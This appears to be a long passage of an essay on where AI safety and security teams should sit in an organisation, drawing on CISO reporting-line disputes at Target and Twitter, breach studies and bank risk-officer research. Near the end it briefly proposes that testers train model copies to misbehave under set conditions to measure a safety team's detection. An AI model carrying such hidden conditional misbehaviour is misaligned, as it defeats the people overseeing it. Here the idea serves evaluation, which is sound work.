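If the evaluation lead who found six failures in 50 attempts had worked in the research group from the start, the engineers would probably have fixed the filter months before the release. The best argument for Chen's view is that an early fix like this would resolve the problem on many projects.

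But if the filter still fails nine days before release, her manager, the head of research, can say that 50 attempts are too few and suggest repeating the test after launch. The advisory group could check this claim in minutes, provided that someone shows it the result. A standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from about 5% to 24%. If the true rate were only 1% and the attempts were independent, six or more failures would occur in about one in 90,000 such tests.

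Starting early lets her partly remedy this. In April, before anyone knows the test results, she and the head of research can agree in writing that more than two failures in 50 will mean a delay, and that the raw results will go to the advisory group the day she gets them. He would then find it awkward to dismiss six failures in August. But he would still set her pay, and could give the next model to a more accommodating evaluator.

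According to The Next Web (TNW), critics of OpenAI's merger make the same objection, that a safety team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product. In the quoted remarks, Chen explains how safety staff would hear of problems sooner, but does not address who prevails when they and the researchers disagree. TNW adds that when a named team is responsible for judging whether a model is too dangerous, regulators and colleagues know whom to ask afterwards. This is harder when the judgement rests with senior people spread across several product teams.

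### Embedded staff with an outside manager

A company can also use a mixed design, in which the evaluation lead sits with the research group and takes her daily tasks from its project leader, while a head of safety outside research sets her pay and decides on her promotion. Her bonus does not depend on the launch. If the project leader calls six failures too few, the head of safety can take them to the advisory group, although the chief executive can still overrule both leaders.

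Rebbitt, cited in a review by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, argues that safety staff are more likely to speak up when they have two lines of authority than when they work in an ordinary hierarchy. The review finds very little evidence, at least in construction, that any one structure works better than another.

The drawbacks are easier to see. The two managers may want different things from the evaluation lead in the same week. The head of safety rarely watches her work, so he may ask the project leader how she is doing, which would give the project leader some influence over her pay again. Engineers who know that she answers to someone else may stop confiding in her. The company can rotate its evaluators to keep them from becoming too loyal to one project, but each move loses some of the knowledge that embedding was meant to provide. Unless the head of safety also has his own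 chips, the project leader can still deny her the computing power she needs for her tests.

OpenAI took the separation further in November 2026, when it announced "embedded assessors" employed by other organisations, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* names as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, their staff may see source code, training data and unfinished models, and talk to the engineers responsible. OpenAI said this would help them "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", which is close to Chen's case for embedding OpenAI's own staff.

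These assessors do not depend on OpenAI's managers for promotion, but they learn less than employees do. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. For now, the rules restrict casual conversations, which are often how an embedded colleague would first hear that something was wrong.

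## The case that backing and authority matter more than the organisation chart

Some argue that a safety team's power depends mostly on having a sponsor who will defend it, a budget that other departments cannot take, a place in the meetings where executives make decisions, and the authority to stop work. An organisation chart is only a rough guide to whether a team has these. By contrast, those who want safety teams outside development and those who want them inside both assume that the reporting line largely determines what a team can achieve.

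Suppose that two AI developers have identical charts, with the head of safety reporting to the chief executive. At the first, the chief executive postponed a launch last year on the head of safety's advice. When the evaluation lead who found six failures in 50 attempts asks the research group for chips, the head of research lends them at once because he expects to lose if she appeals. At the second, the chief executive has not met the head of safety since the spring, and the head of research promises to look into the same request but lets the nine days pass. Neither dispute reaches the chief executive, but how each chief executive has treated the head of safety in the past determines whether the evaluation lead gets the chips.

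The organisation chart still affects how much backing a team gets. A manager who sets a team's budget and pay is well placed to sponsor it, and a team five levels down may struggle to find anyone who will. The disagreement is over how much a company gains by changing reporting lines if the same people keep the same priorities.

### The argument over Target's security chief

In 2013 intruders stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer. The following June, Target (2014) announced that it had hired Brad Maiorino from General Motors as its CISO and that he would report to the CIO. Several security experts thought this was a mistake, and the editors of *NewsBites* (2014), a newsletter from the training organisation SANS, argued about it.

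Shawn Henry, who had spent more than two decades at the FBI, said that having a CISO report to the CIO was like having an auditor report to the chief financial officer. He wanted CISOs to report to a chief security officer or a CRO instead. Stephen Northcutt, who had seen the conflict in practice, wrote that if the CIO's bonus depends on a rollout date, the security person "may be quietly told to hush".

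John Pescatore, who had dealt with many CISOs as clients of the research firm Gartner, replied that every executive wants to deliver projects, so moving the CISO would only change whose projects security delayed. He thought people were mistaking a difference in judgement for a conflict of interest. The CISO believes the danger of a break-in outweighs the disruption to the business, and the CIO is rarely the only executive who disagrees. Pescatore had looked at companies that moved the CISO out of the IT department, including some that later moved the post back, and reported "zero real-world correlation" between the move and better or worse security. Among CISOs who worked under a finance or operations chief, as many felt they had lost influence over IT as felt they could now get round the CIO's objections. In his experience, the companies with the best records were those where the CISO worked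 well with the boss, whichever executive that was.

Pescatore's own exceptions narrow this claim considerably. He found more security problems where the CISO sat too low to report directly to a top executive. He also wrote that making the CISO the CIO's equal had "never worked well", though he admitted that he had little data on it. So he did think that rank mattered, but he thought it made little difference which top executive the CISO reported to. He did not say how many companies he had looked at or how he had judged their security. Good security could also be the cause of good working relationships, since a chief executive probably finds it easier to get on with a CISO who has not just had a breach.

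*Maybe it really does matter who the CISO reports to* (2014), a reply in the trade magazine CSO, cited survey figures that linked reporting to the CIO with larger losses. It accepted that a CISO's relationship with the boss is critically important, but argued that reporting outside IT reduces the conflict of interest and lets the CISO raise problems with top leadership. It also recommended making the CISO and CIO peers, an arrangement that Pescatore said had never worked.

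The two positions are easier to reconcile if the reporting line is partly a symptom of how much executives care about security. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Can the CISO Reporting Line Reveal Intel on Data Breach Causation?*, a breach investigator wants to know after an incident whether the company had the competence to run security, gave it enough resources and power, and ranked it below short-term profit. Companies now seldom disclose the answers, so he infers them from where the CISO reports. He also thinks reporting to a CIO is harmful in itself, because the CIO then controls which rules the CISO can apply, but his inference would work even if it were harmless. Executives who care little about security may both underfund it and place it low in the company, and moving the CISO up would not then make them care more.

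### Posts that reassure outsiders

After a public failure, customers and regulators can see whom a company hires but not who wins its internal arguments. Hiring a respected expert takes a few months and costs a salary, while letting that expert delay products may cost far more. A company can therefore get much of the benefit to its reputation from the appointment alone, even if its managers make decisions as before. A study of banks raised a similar worry when it found that their use of risky derivatives rose after they appointed chief risk officers.

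An appointment can become symbolic without anyone intending it. A chief executive may make it sincerely, then lose interest once press coverage fades. Titles are a poor guide to authority. The Infosecurity Magazine investigator notes that some companies have several "chief" information security officers, so no single person is accountable. A better check is to ask for an example of a release that the company delayed or changed because the new executive objected. Even a largely symbolic appointment can give a famous expert some power, because their resignation would embarrass the company that advertised the hire.

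### Zatko at Twitter

In July 2020 a 17-year-old and his friends phoned employees of Twitter (now X), pretending to be from its IT support, and some employees gave them their passwords. The callers took over the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others and used them to ask the public for Bitcoin. Twitter had no CISO at the time and hired one, Rinki Sethi, that September, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter hires influential hacker Peiter ‘Mudge’ Zatko as security boss*. In November it also created the post of head of security for Peiter Zatko, a hacker known as Mudge, who had a "broad mandate" and reported to the chief executive, Jack Dorsey (BusinessLIVE's *Twitter hires veteran hacker Mudge as head of security* (2020)).

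Most of what is known about the next fourteen months comes from Whistleblower Aid's *Protected & Sensitive Whistleblower Disclosure* (2022), which Zatko's lawyers sent to three US government agencies. The lawyers say he accepted the job on the promise of Dorsey's support, and that hiring him let Twitter "claim credit" for tackling its security problems aggressively.

Few security chiefs have had a stronger formal position than Zatko. He ran information security, privacy, physical security, internal IT and the enforcement of content rules, with hundreds of staff and thousands of contractors, and no CIO ranked above him. But according to the lawyers, Dorsey was barely present in 2021. He and Zatko had at most six one-to-one calls in twelve months, each under half an hour, and Dorsey spoke perhaps fifty words in total. Other senior executives used Dorsey's absence to pursue their own interests.

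Zatko still achieved a good deal within his own departments. He recruited a privacy engineering team, obtained more security staff, and oversaw a cut in the backlog of user-safety cases from more than a million to about 200,000. He had much less control over staff outside them. Managers in charge of product releases could override security and privacy objections, and his lawyers wrote that he tried and failed to end this. They gave the example of Fleets, a feature for disappearing posts, which Twitter launched without fixing serious problems found at the last minute. Top executives could earn more than $10 million for increasing daily users, but nothing for improving security.

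Zatko's access to the board produced mixed results. In February 2021, a company lawyer told him to describe his findings to the directors orally and in general terms rather than send his detailed written report. In May, he made sure that the board's risk committee received accurate figures on a process for developing and testing software safely. Directors had heard for years that the process was nearly complete, but Twitter had only a template, introduced in roughly 8% to 12% of projects. One director was furious at having been misled. Another executive then called Zatko to complain that he had given the committee this information.

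Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, replaced Dorsey on 29 November 2021. Zatko still reported directly to the chief executive, as Computer Weekly noted, but Agrawal had been responsible for many of the systems Zatko was criticising. In December the two disagreed over a document for the risk committee. It stated that 92% of employees' computers had security software, but omitted that the software was reporting about a third of those computers as insecure. Zatko objected, and Agrawal said the committee would get the document unchanged. In January Zatko began to document what he considered fraud. Agrawal dismissed him on the 19th, seven weeks after taking over.

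Twitter, however, said it had fired Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance", and that his account was full of inconsistencies and lacked context, according to Good Morning America. In a statement quoted by TRT World, it also called the timing "opportunistic", since the allegations became public while Elon Musk was trying to get out of his agreement to buy the company. Zatko's lawyers say he started preparing the disclosure in early March 2022, before Musk had shown any interest.

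The disclosure is an accusation by a dismissed executive, with many passages blacked out. It includes some evidence from the time, such as messages that employees exchanged during the December committee meeting, one of which reads "This is not accurate." The messages support his complaint about the document but don't show whether he led his departments well. Zatko's direct line did not protect him, whether the new chief executive removed a critic, as Zatko alleged, or dismissed him for poor performance, as Twitter said. The value of a direct line depends on the current chief executive, and Zatko's had apparently lost much of its value while Dorsey was still in office.

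When Altman gave up direct oversight of OpenAI's safety and security teams, both moved further from the top of the organisation chart. But a less senior executive with more time for their requests could be more useful to them, so it is impossible to tell from the chart alone whether they gained or lost.

### Rights that outlast a sponsor

Those who favour formal structure can accept almost all of this and reach the opposite conclusion. Dorsey's support was a personal promise, so it ended when he left, if not before. Zatko had no right to send the board a written report over other executives' objections, and apparently nothing prevented the chief executive from dismissing him at once. If the dismissal had required a board vote, Agrawal would have had to explain it to directors who had already caught the company giving them misleading figures. But those directors had just chosen Agrawal and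 might well have sided with him.

Events at Twitter after Musk bought it on 27 October 2022 give this answer some support. Musk dismissed half the employees. On 10 November, the CISO Lea Kissner, the chief privacy officer Damien Kieran and the chief compliance officer Marianne Fogarty resigned. They did so the day before Twitter had to report to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, on its compliance with an order about user data (The Record's *FTC tracking developments at Twitter with 'deep concern' after CISO resigns* (2022)). Kissner had become interim CISO only in January, when Zatko and Sethi were both leaving, according to The Org.

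The order dated from 2011, and the FTC strengthened it in May 2022, when Twitter paid a $150 million penalty for violating it. It bound the company under Dorsey, Agrawal and Musk, but it did not keep the security programme intact. Testimony in the US Department of Justice's 2023 court filing, *Opposition to X Corp.’s Motion for Protective Order*, indicated that 37% to 50% of the programme lacked effective management after the departures. Kieran testified that Musk's haste to launch a paid subscription had forced the security team to bypass checks that the order required, according to ABC17 News' *Elon Musk should be forced to testify on X’s ‘chaotic environment’*.

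But the order gave an outside body, the FTC, a reason and the legal power to question the company. In July 2023 X complained to a court that the FTC had sent it 16 demand letters since the takeover and that the investigation was biased and had "spiraled out of control", according to Fortune (2023). X asked the court to end the order. In September the government opposed this and argued that Musk should have to testify. Newsday reported that the government relied on what five former employees had told the FTC. If the security checks had rested only on Dorsey's or Agrawal's wishes, Musk could have dropped them without answering to anyone.

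A rule that a company writes for itself is weaker. A new chief executive at OpenAI would inherit the power to reject the advisory group's recommendations and could rewrite the framework that gives the group its role. Supporters of the third view would add that such rights also need a sponsor at the start, because someone powerful has to want them before a company grants them.

### Evidence that could separate the two views

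The most useful comparison would follow companies whose chief executive changes while the security or safety team's reporting line stays the same. Some teams would have written rights, such as a fixed budget and a board vote before anyone dismisses their head, and others would have only the chief executive's goodwill. Suppose that both groups get 80% of their serious findings fixed before release under a supportive chief executive. If the share falls to 50% in both groups after that executive leaves, the rights made no difference. If it falls to 50% in teams without the rights but only to 75% in teams with them, the rights preserved most of the benefit of the executive's support.

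The reverse comparison would keep the same people and change the reporting line. Pescatore describes companies that moved the CISO out of IT and back again. They might have provided this comparison, but he did not record how many there were, who else changed jobs at the time, or what happened to their security.

Twitter is a poor test because it changed owners and lost its security leaders and half its workforce within weeks. Planned retirements of chief executives would be a better test, since companies in crisis often replace several people at once. The effect of written rights is also hard to isolate, because companies that grant them may already have executives who care about security. A law that required every company above a certain size to grant the same rights would partly solve this, because researchers could compare companies just above the threshold with those just below it.

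Researchers would also have to measure backing before they knew the results. Otherwise the third view is nearly impossible to refute, because anyone can explain a team's success or failure afterwards by saying that it had or lacked backing. Researchers could record how often the chief executive meets the head of the team, what share of the team's budget requests the chief executive grants, and who won the team's last ten disputes with product managers.

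## What studies of corporate security offices show

Few companies build advanced AI, but thousands employ a CISO, so researchers can compare companies whose CISOs report to the CIO with those whose CISOs report to someone else. These comparisons do not show that moving a CISO out of the IT department prevents breaches. The more careful studies found fewer breaches where a senior IT executive was among the company's top managers, or where one central office controlled IT, and a company can have either arrangement without separating security from IT.

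### Whom CISOs report to

In a 2026 survey of 662 CISOs by IANS and the recruitment firm Artico Search, 64% reported to an IT executive such as the CIO or the chief technology officer, according to MSSP Alert. CSO Online's *It’s time to rethink CISO reporting lines* (2026) says 11% reported to the chief executive and 5% each to the finance chief, the CRO, the legal counsel and other business roles. IANS and Artico Search sell services to security executives, so they have an interest in presenting the post as increasingly important, but no obvious reason to exaggerate how many CISOs still work under IT.

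CISOs' reporting lines differ greatly by rank and company size. Among CISOs with executive-level titles, 44% at companies with revenue above $1 billion reported outside IT, compared with 64% at smaller companies, according to Hunt Scanlon's *2026 Report Finds Executive-Level CISO Titles More Prevalent than Ever*. Sweeney wrote for TechTarget that executive-level CISOs were three times as likely as director-level CISOs to report to a business executive. In IANS's 2025 figures, 35% of executive-level CISOs at smaller companies reported to the chief executive, compared with 12% at larger ones. Only 3% of director-level CISOs at large companies did.

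Other surveys give quite different figures for the share of CISOs who report to the chief executive. In 2016 it was 14%, according to Security Magazine's *Only 1 in 7 CISOs has Access to the CEO* (2016), citing a survey by the professional association ISACA and the RSA Conference. In 2018 the consultancy PwC put it at 40%. Security Intelligence noticed that PwC's answers added up to more than 100% and concluded that they probably included dotted-line (secondary) reporting. *Why CISOs should report to the CEO* (Kell, 2024) gives a figure of one in five, but this came from interviews with 50 executives by YL Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in cybersecurity. A partner at the firm argued that the share was far too low.

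These samples and questions differ too much to show whether the share of CISOs who report to the chief executive has changed since 2016.

### The survey behind the Target dispute

The figures CSO used against Pescatore in 2014 came from that year's Global State of Information Security Survey, which PwC conducted with the magazines CSO and CIO. The survey had more than 9,000 respondents worldwide. Organisations whose CISO reported to the CIO had 14% more downtime from security incidents and 46% higher financial losses than those whose CISO reported to the chief executive. The 2013 survey had shown differences in the same direction.

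Company size alone could produce a gap like this. For example, small companies might lose $1 million a year to security incidents and large ones $3 million, regardless of who the CISO reports to. If 80% of the companies whose CISO reports to the chief executive were small, their average loss would be $1.4 million. If only 48% of the companies whose CISO reports to the CIO were small, their average would be $2.04 million, or 46% more. The IANS figures suggest that size and reporting line are connected in this way, and CSO's article doesn't mention any adjustment for size.

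The respondents also estimated their own losses. Companies have no common method for this, so one may count only the cost of investigators while another includes lost customers. A CISO who has won the right to report to the chief executive may also prefer a low estimate.

One result from the same survey is more favourable to a senior reporting line. According to *Why the CISO should be a peer not an underling*, an article by the software vendor IKANOW, the companies that PwC called leaders had CISOs who reported to top executives. These companies detected more incidents than others but reported lower losses. Better detection should have raised their reported losses, since companies that miss intrusions normally underreport what they lose. But the leaders probably differed from other companies in much more than their reporting lines.

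In 2021, ISACA and the technology company HCL sent a survey to more than 3,600 certified security managers. Respondents were about equally confident in their organisation's ability to detect attacks whether the security team reported to a CISO or a CIO, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The comparison is imprecise because some of those CISOs may themselves have reported to a CIO, and confidence is a poor measure of actual ability.

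### Why breach figures can mislead

Companies often reorganise security because of a breach. Karanja and Rosso (2017), in *The Chief Information Security Officer*, mention that Target and Neiman Marcus each hired their first CISO after intruders stole customers' card details. A breach at a competitor can have the same effect. Gao (2023), in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons*, found that companies were more likely to have a CISO in the top management team when others in their industry had suffered breaches.

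When companies change the CISO's reporting line after a breach, a harmless reporting line can look dangerous. Suppose that 1,000 companies start the year with the CISO under the CIO, and that the reporting line has no effect on breaches. Of these, 200 have weak defences and a 30% chance of a breach in any year, while the other 800 have a 5% chance. About 100 companies suffer a breach that year. By December, 40% of those companies and 5% of the rest have moved the CISO under the chief executive.

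| | CISO now under the chief executive | CISO still under the CIO |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 85 | 915 |
| Breaches in the year of the move | 40 (47%) | 60 (7%) |
| Expected breaches in the next year | 12 (14%) | 88 (10%) |

A researcher who compares the two groups in the year of the move would wrongly conclude that reporting to the chief executive makes breaches about seven times as likely. Comparing breaches in the following year removes most of this error but not all, because companies with weak defences are more likely to have had a breach and therefore to have moved the CISO. A researcher who follows only the 85 companies that made the move would see their breaches fall from 40 to 12 and reach the opposite conclusion, also wrong, that the new reporting line prevented 70% of breaches.

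Better detection causes a different error, because an office that notices more intrusions can record more incidents even when fewer occur. Suppose a company suffers 20 intrusions a year and its security office notices eight. The office moves under the chief executive, gets more staff, prevents four of the 20 intrusions and notices 12 of the remaining 16. Recorded incidents rise by half although the company is safer.

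In *The Roles of IT Strategies and Security Investments*, Li, Yoo and Kettinger (2021) found that security spending was associated with fewer breaches in less digitalised US hospitals but more breaches in highly digitalised ones. Better detection may explain the higher number, although new security tools can also add complexity and create openings for intruders.

Researchers who rely on public announcements also miss breaches that a company notices but does not disclose. Gao found that companies notified the US securities regulator of breaches sooner when they paid their technology executives more, and later when they paid their other executives more. A reorganisation that changes who decides on disclosure could therefore change the public record of breaches without affecting the breaches themselves.

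Job titles are a third source of error, because companies use them inconsistently. Suppose each of 20 companies has a group CISO who reports to the chief executive and three divisional CISOs who report to divisional CIOs. A survey of each company's most senior CISO would find that all of them report to the chief executive, while a survey of everyone with the title would find that 25% do. The meaning of "security" also varies. Karanja and Rosso reproduce 2015 figures, mainly from a trade magazine's survey, on where security offices report in different industries. IT departments are among the main answers in only two industries, whereas 19% of healthcare security offices report to the facilities department. Many of these offices probably guard buildings.

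Misclassifying companies' reporting lines tends to make a real effect look smaller. Suppose the true breach rate is 6% under one reporting line and 10% under another. If the researcher puts a quarter of the companies in each group into the wrong one, the observed rates are 7% and 9%, so the observed difference is half the true one.

### New posts and replacements

*What do we need to know about the Chief Information Security Officer?* (2025), a literature review, still described research on CISOs as "nascent". Karanja and Rosso's study is one of the few to look directly at the reporting line. They searched news databases for companies that announced the hiring of a CISO between 2010 and 2014, and found 55. Each read the announcements separately, and they checked the reporting lines against company reports and organization charts, which makes their data unusually reliable on what each title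 meant.

Of the 35 newly created posts, 20 reported to the chief executive and six to the CIO. Of the 19 replacements in existing posts, six reported to the chief executive and ten to the CIO. Excluding posts with other or unknown reporting lines, 77% of new posts and 38% of replacements reported to the chief executive. A difference this large would arise by chance in about one in 90 samples.

Karanja and Rosso suggest that creating a new senior post is probably easier politically than changing whom an existing post reports to. This fits the figures, but so does a simpler explanation. Companies that created the post early, when security still belonged to the IT department, had more time for its first holder to leave and be replaced by 2010. The study does not show that companies demoted the post when its first holder left, because it did not follow the same companies through both appointments.

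Nearly half of the 55 CISOs reported to the chief executive, far more than in the surveys of 2016 and 2026, possibly because companies issue press releases mainly for appointments that are senior or that they want customers to notice. Karanja and Rosso did not measure breaches and left open whether hiring a CISO had improved security. A practitioner they cite had already claimed in 2007 that CISOs were moving from reporting to the CIO to reporting to the chief executive, but in 2026, 64% still reported to an IT executive.

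### IT executives in the top team

In the most informative study of breaches, *The association between top management involvement and compensation and information security breaches*, Kwon, Rees Ulmer and Wang (2013) found that breaches were less likely at companies with an IT executive in the top management team. The study did not measure the CISO's reporting line. An earlier version, in Kwon's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on Information Risk Management in Electronic Markets* (2010), gives detailed estimates. It covers 1,462 large and medium-sized US listed companies and 232 breaches that the press reported between 2003 and 2008.

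Kwon looked for a CIO, chief security officer or CISO among the five to nine top executives whose pay each company disclosed, and found one at 283 companies. Companies with such an executive had 31% lower odds of a breach the following year, after adjustment for profitability and the industry's use of IT. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% lower odds to 5% higher, and narrowly misses statistical significance.

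Kwon recorded the executives a year before the breaches, so those breaches could not have prompted the appointments. But the time lag does not rule out the possibility that a well-run company both promotes its CIO and patches its computers promptly. The breach count also depends on what companies noticed and the press reported. The estimate understates the benefit of a powerful IT executive if the executive helps the company notice more intrusions, and overstates it if the executive helps keep them out of the news.

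Kwon's second measure largely avoids the detection problem because it relies on outside auditors, rather than the security office, to notice weaknesses. US law requires these auditors to assess the internal controls of listed companies, and Kwon counted 158 cases in which the controls had IT-related weaknesses. The odds of a weakness were 52% lower where an IT executive was in the top team (confidence interval 10% to 74% lower). But the assessment concerns the systems behind a company's accounts, so a company can pass it even if intruders are copying its customer files.

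The result does not favour moving the CISO away from the CIO, because a company counts as having an IT executive in the top team whether its CISO works under a powerful CIO or reports to the chief executive. Most of the executives Kwon found in those years were probably CIOs. Even in 2018, only 5% of the world's 100 most valuable companies listed a CISO or chief security officer among the leaders on their websites (KrebsOnSecurity, 2018). The estimates also depend on the statistical model. Turnover among IT executives was significantly linked with breaches in Kwon's dissertation, but not in another version of the study.

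*The Impact of Executives' IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches* found that companies whose chief executives had IT expertise had fewer reported breaches from 2005 to 2017. If the expertise caused the difference, reporting directly to the chief executive may help a CISO only when the chief executive understands the CISO's warnings.

Gao's dissertation compares reporting lines at companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies. Gao found that companies with greater security awareness tended to have lower operating income, but the link was weaker where the CISO reported to an executive outside IT. Operating income does not depend on how many intrusions a security office notices, so this result avoids the detection problem. But it is weak evidence about safety, because reporting outside IT may help a CISO choose more useful protections or make the CISO more willing to drop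 expensive ones, and either would improve the income figures.

The same dissertation found that companies with a CISO in the top team obtained more patents on average. The advantage was 14.7% where the CISO had mostly worked in the company's own industry. Senior security staff therefore need not slow new products, though innovative companies may be quicker to appoint them.

### Central control at universities

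*IT Centralization, Security Outsourcing, and Cybersecurity Breaches* (Liu, Huang and Lucas, 2017) avoids the problem of job titles by looking at who makes IT decisions. It covers 505 US universities and colleges over four years. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches than those that left them to individual departments. According to Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020), the final version, with 504 institutions, reached the same conclusion.

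A central office can afford a security specialist, which a single department rarely can, and it can warn the whole university when one department discovers a weakness. If this is why centralisation helps, it should help most at universities with the most varied computers and software, which take more expertise to protect. Liu, Huang and Lucas found this pattern, which makes it less likely that centralised universities did better only because they had better managers. They also did not use decisions from the same year to explain a year's breaches, because a breach may prompt a university to spend heavily on security.

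The researchers still relied on recorded breaches. A central office probably notices more intrusions than scattered departments do, so the real advantage of centralising could be larger than they found. However, universities that centralise may differ from others in ways the researchers could not measure.

This is weak evidence against separating CISOs from IT. A powerful central IT office often has a CIO at its head, and the university's security staff may benefit from working there. An equally central security office outside IT might do better still, but the study did not test this.

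### Budgets

There is even less evidence on budgets. IANS's advisers claim that a CISO gains money by staying in the IT department, but they base this on what IT departments are used to spending, not on a comparison of budgets. In the 2026 survey, 52% of CISOs said they could not manage their responsibilities with the resources they had, but this overall figure does not show whether those under a CIO were better off. In the YL Ventures survey, 43% of respondents were increasing their budgets. Only about ten of the 50 reported to the chief executive, so a comparison by reporting line would mean little.

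Even a large survey would have trouble comparing security budgets, because changing the CISO's reporting line can change which costs the budget includes. Suppose a company spends $8 million a year on security, including $3 million for firewalls and the staff who run them. If the CISO moves under the chief executive but the firewalls stay with IT, the CISO's budget falls to $5 million even though the company spends as much on protection as before. A researcher would have to count the same security tasks at every company, whichever department paid for them. It would also be unclear whether the new reporting line led to a larger budget or the reverse, because a chief executive who has just approved a large increase may want to supervise how the CISO spends it.

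### Comparing AI developers

At an AI developer, the people with most reason to resist tighter security are probably the researchers who want quick access to model weights and the executives who set release dates, rather than the CIO. Studies of whether CISOs should report outside IT therefore have limited relevance to a security team that might move under a head of research. The findings on central control are somewhat more relevant, since a developer's research groups may also run different systems and be unable to afford their own specialists.

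Counting breaches at AI developers would take too long to show whether reporting lines matter. Suppose that a developer has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year and that a better reporting line would reduce it to 7%, roughly the effect Kwon estimated. A researcher would need data from about 1,350 company-years under each reporting line to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference with the usual statistical test. Collecting that much data from twelve developers would take more than 200 years.

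A developer could learn more from tests in which it knows the number of dangers in advance. Outside testers could make 50 similar break-in attempts before a reorganisation and 50 after it. If the security team notices 20 before and 35 after, its detection has improved, regardless of how the number of real incidents changed. For the safety team, the testers could train copies of a model to misbehave under certain conditions and count how many the team catches. The developer would also have to record what executives did about each finding, because they could overrule the team even if it caught every fault.

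## What studies of banks and internal auditors show

Failures are easier to observe at banks than in corporate security offices, which rarely know how many intrusions they missed. A bank that takes too much risk eventually loses money, and investors can see the loss. Large US banks also publish who their top executives are and what they earn, so researchers can tell roughly how much standing the chief risk officer (CRO) has. The financial crisis of 2007–2008, when mortgages and the securities built on them lost much of their value, tested every bank at about the same time. Researchers could therefore record how each bank organized risk management in 2006 and see which banks later did badly.

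The studies' results conflict. Banks did better in the financial crisis if their chief risk officer (CRO) reported to the board, or if their risk managers had high standing. But banks also bought more risky derivatives after appointing a CRO, and in one experiment internal auditors reported less risk to a board committee than to management.

### Reporting to the board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, collected data on 372 US banks but could determine whom the chief risk officer reported to at only 85 of the larger ones. When they checked 25 other banks at random, none had published all the details they needed.

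Of the 85 banks, seven had a chief risk officer (CRO) who reported to the board, and six had one who reported to the chief executive. The other 72 were a mixed group. Before the crisis, most banks had a head of risk instead of a CRO, and that person usually reported to the chief financial officer.

Shares in the 85 banks lost 26% on average between July 2007 and December 2008. After adjustment for size, capital, lending and board make-up, banks whose CRO reported to the board returned 24 percentage points more than the mixed group, and those whose CRO reported to the chief executive returned 28 points less. Other sets of adjustments gave similar or larger gaps, and profits followed the same pattern.

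These differences are large, but they come from 13 banks. A single bank whose shares did 70 points better than expected would raise the average of a group of seven by ten points. A cautious board might also both insist on hearing from the CRO and refuse to buy mortgage securities. Aebi and his co-authors acknowledge that unmeasured differences like this could affect their results and that they had no valid statistical way to correct for them.

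The study found no sign that having the CRO among the top executives helped. Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one, unless the committee met often. The main estimate is a loss of 31 points for having a committee and a gain of 5 points for each meeting a year, so a committee would have to meet six or seven times a year to offset that loss. The average committee met about four times. This doesn't make seven meetings a rule, but the pattern suggests that a reporting line to the board helps little if the directors seldom use it.

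Banks with more independent directors did not do better either, and in some estimates they did worse. Aebi and colleagues think boards may have pushed banks before the crisis to increase shareholders' wealth by taking risks that later turned out badly. A CRO who reported directly to such a board would be warning people who wanted growth as much as the chief executive did.

### An index of risk managers' standing

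Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured how much power a bank gave its risk managers. They covered 72 listed bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, which together held 78% of US banking assets at the end of 2007. For each year from 1994 to 2009 they calculated a risk management index from six facts:

- whether the bank had a CRO or someone with an equivalent job
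- whether the CRO was an executive officer
- whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives
- how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average one

The index's weights come from principal component analysis, which chooses them so that one number captures as much of the variation between banks as possible. The index leaves out the reporting line, so a bank whose CRO reports to the chief executive could score as highly as one whose CRO reports to the board. This makes it closer to a measure of the CRO's backing than of the CRO's independence.

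The main outcome was tail risk, the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about 12 or 13 days). It averaged 4.7% across the whole period. Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index, a typical difference between banks, had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. When the researchers compared each bank only with itself in other years, the reduction was 13.2%. For an average bank, this means losing about 4.4% or 4.1% on a very bad day instead of 4.7%.

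Banks with a high index before the crisis also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns during it. In normal years, banks with a high index still had higher profits, but their share returns were no better or worse. This is mildly reassuring, because Aebi and colleagues had warned that a powerful CRO might cost a bank money in good times.

It is less clear how having a strong risk manager would have produced these results. In an earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with a high index held fewer mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee and traded fewer derivatives. In the main regressions of the 2012 version, neither link is statistically significant once the researchers allow fully for the size of the largest banks. Strong risk managers may have helped in another way, such as by improving ordinary lending, but the study does not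 show that they kept their banks out of the assets at the centre of the crisis.

Caution may also explain both why some banks take fewer risks and why they think more highly of risk managers. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this when they looked at banks after the Russian financial crisis of 1998. Banks with heavy losses on their worst days that year had a lower index in the following decade, and they did not strengthen their risk management more than other banks did. Comparing a bank with itself over time removes any permanent difference in caution, but a bank that has just become more cautious after a scare may sell risky assets and promote its CRO in the same year.

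To deal with this, the researchers predicted each bank's index from how much the indexes of other similar-sized banks had risen between 1998 and 2000. A higher index was still linked to lower tail risk. But the method assumes that reforms at those other banks were connected with the bank's later risk only through its own risk management. That is hard to verify, since similar-sized banks may also have reacted similarly to the loosening of US banking law in 1999.

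When the researchers examined the CRO's relative pay and the quality of the board committee separately, higher profits in the crisis were associated mainly with the CRO's pay. Lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with an active committee that had financial experience. A powerful risk officer and an attentive board may therefore have different effects, although neither measure alone was clearly linked to tail risk when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time.

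### How a control post can add risk

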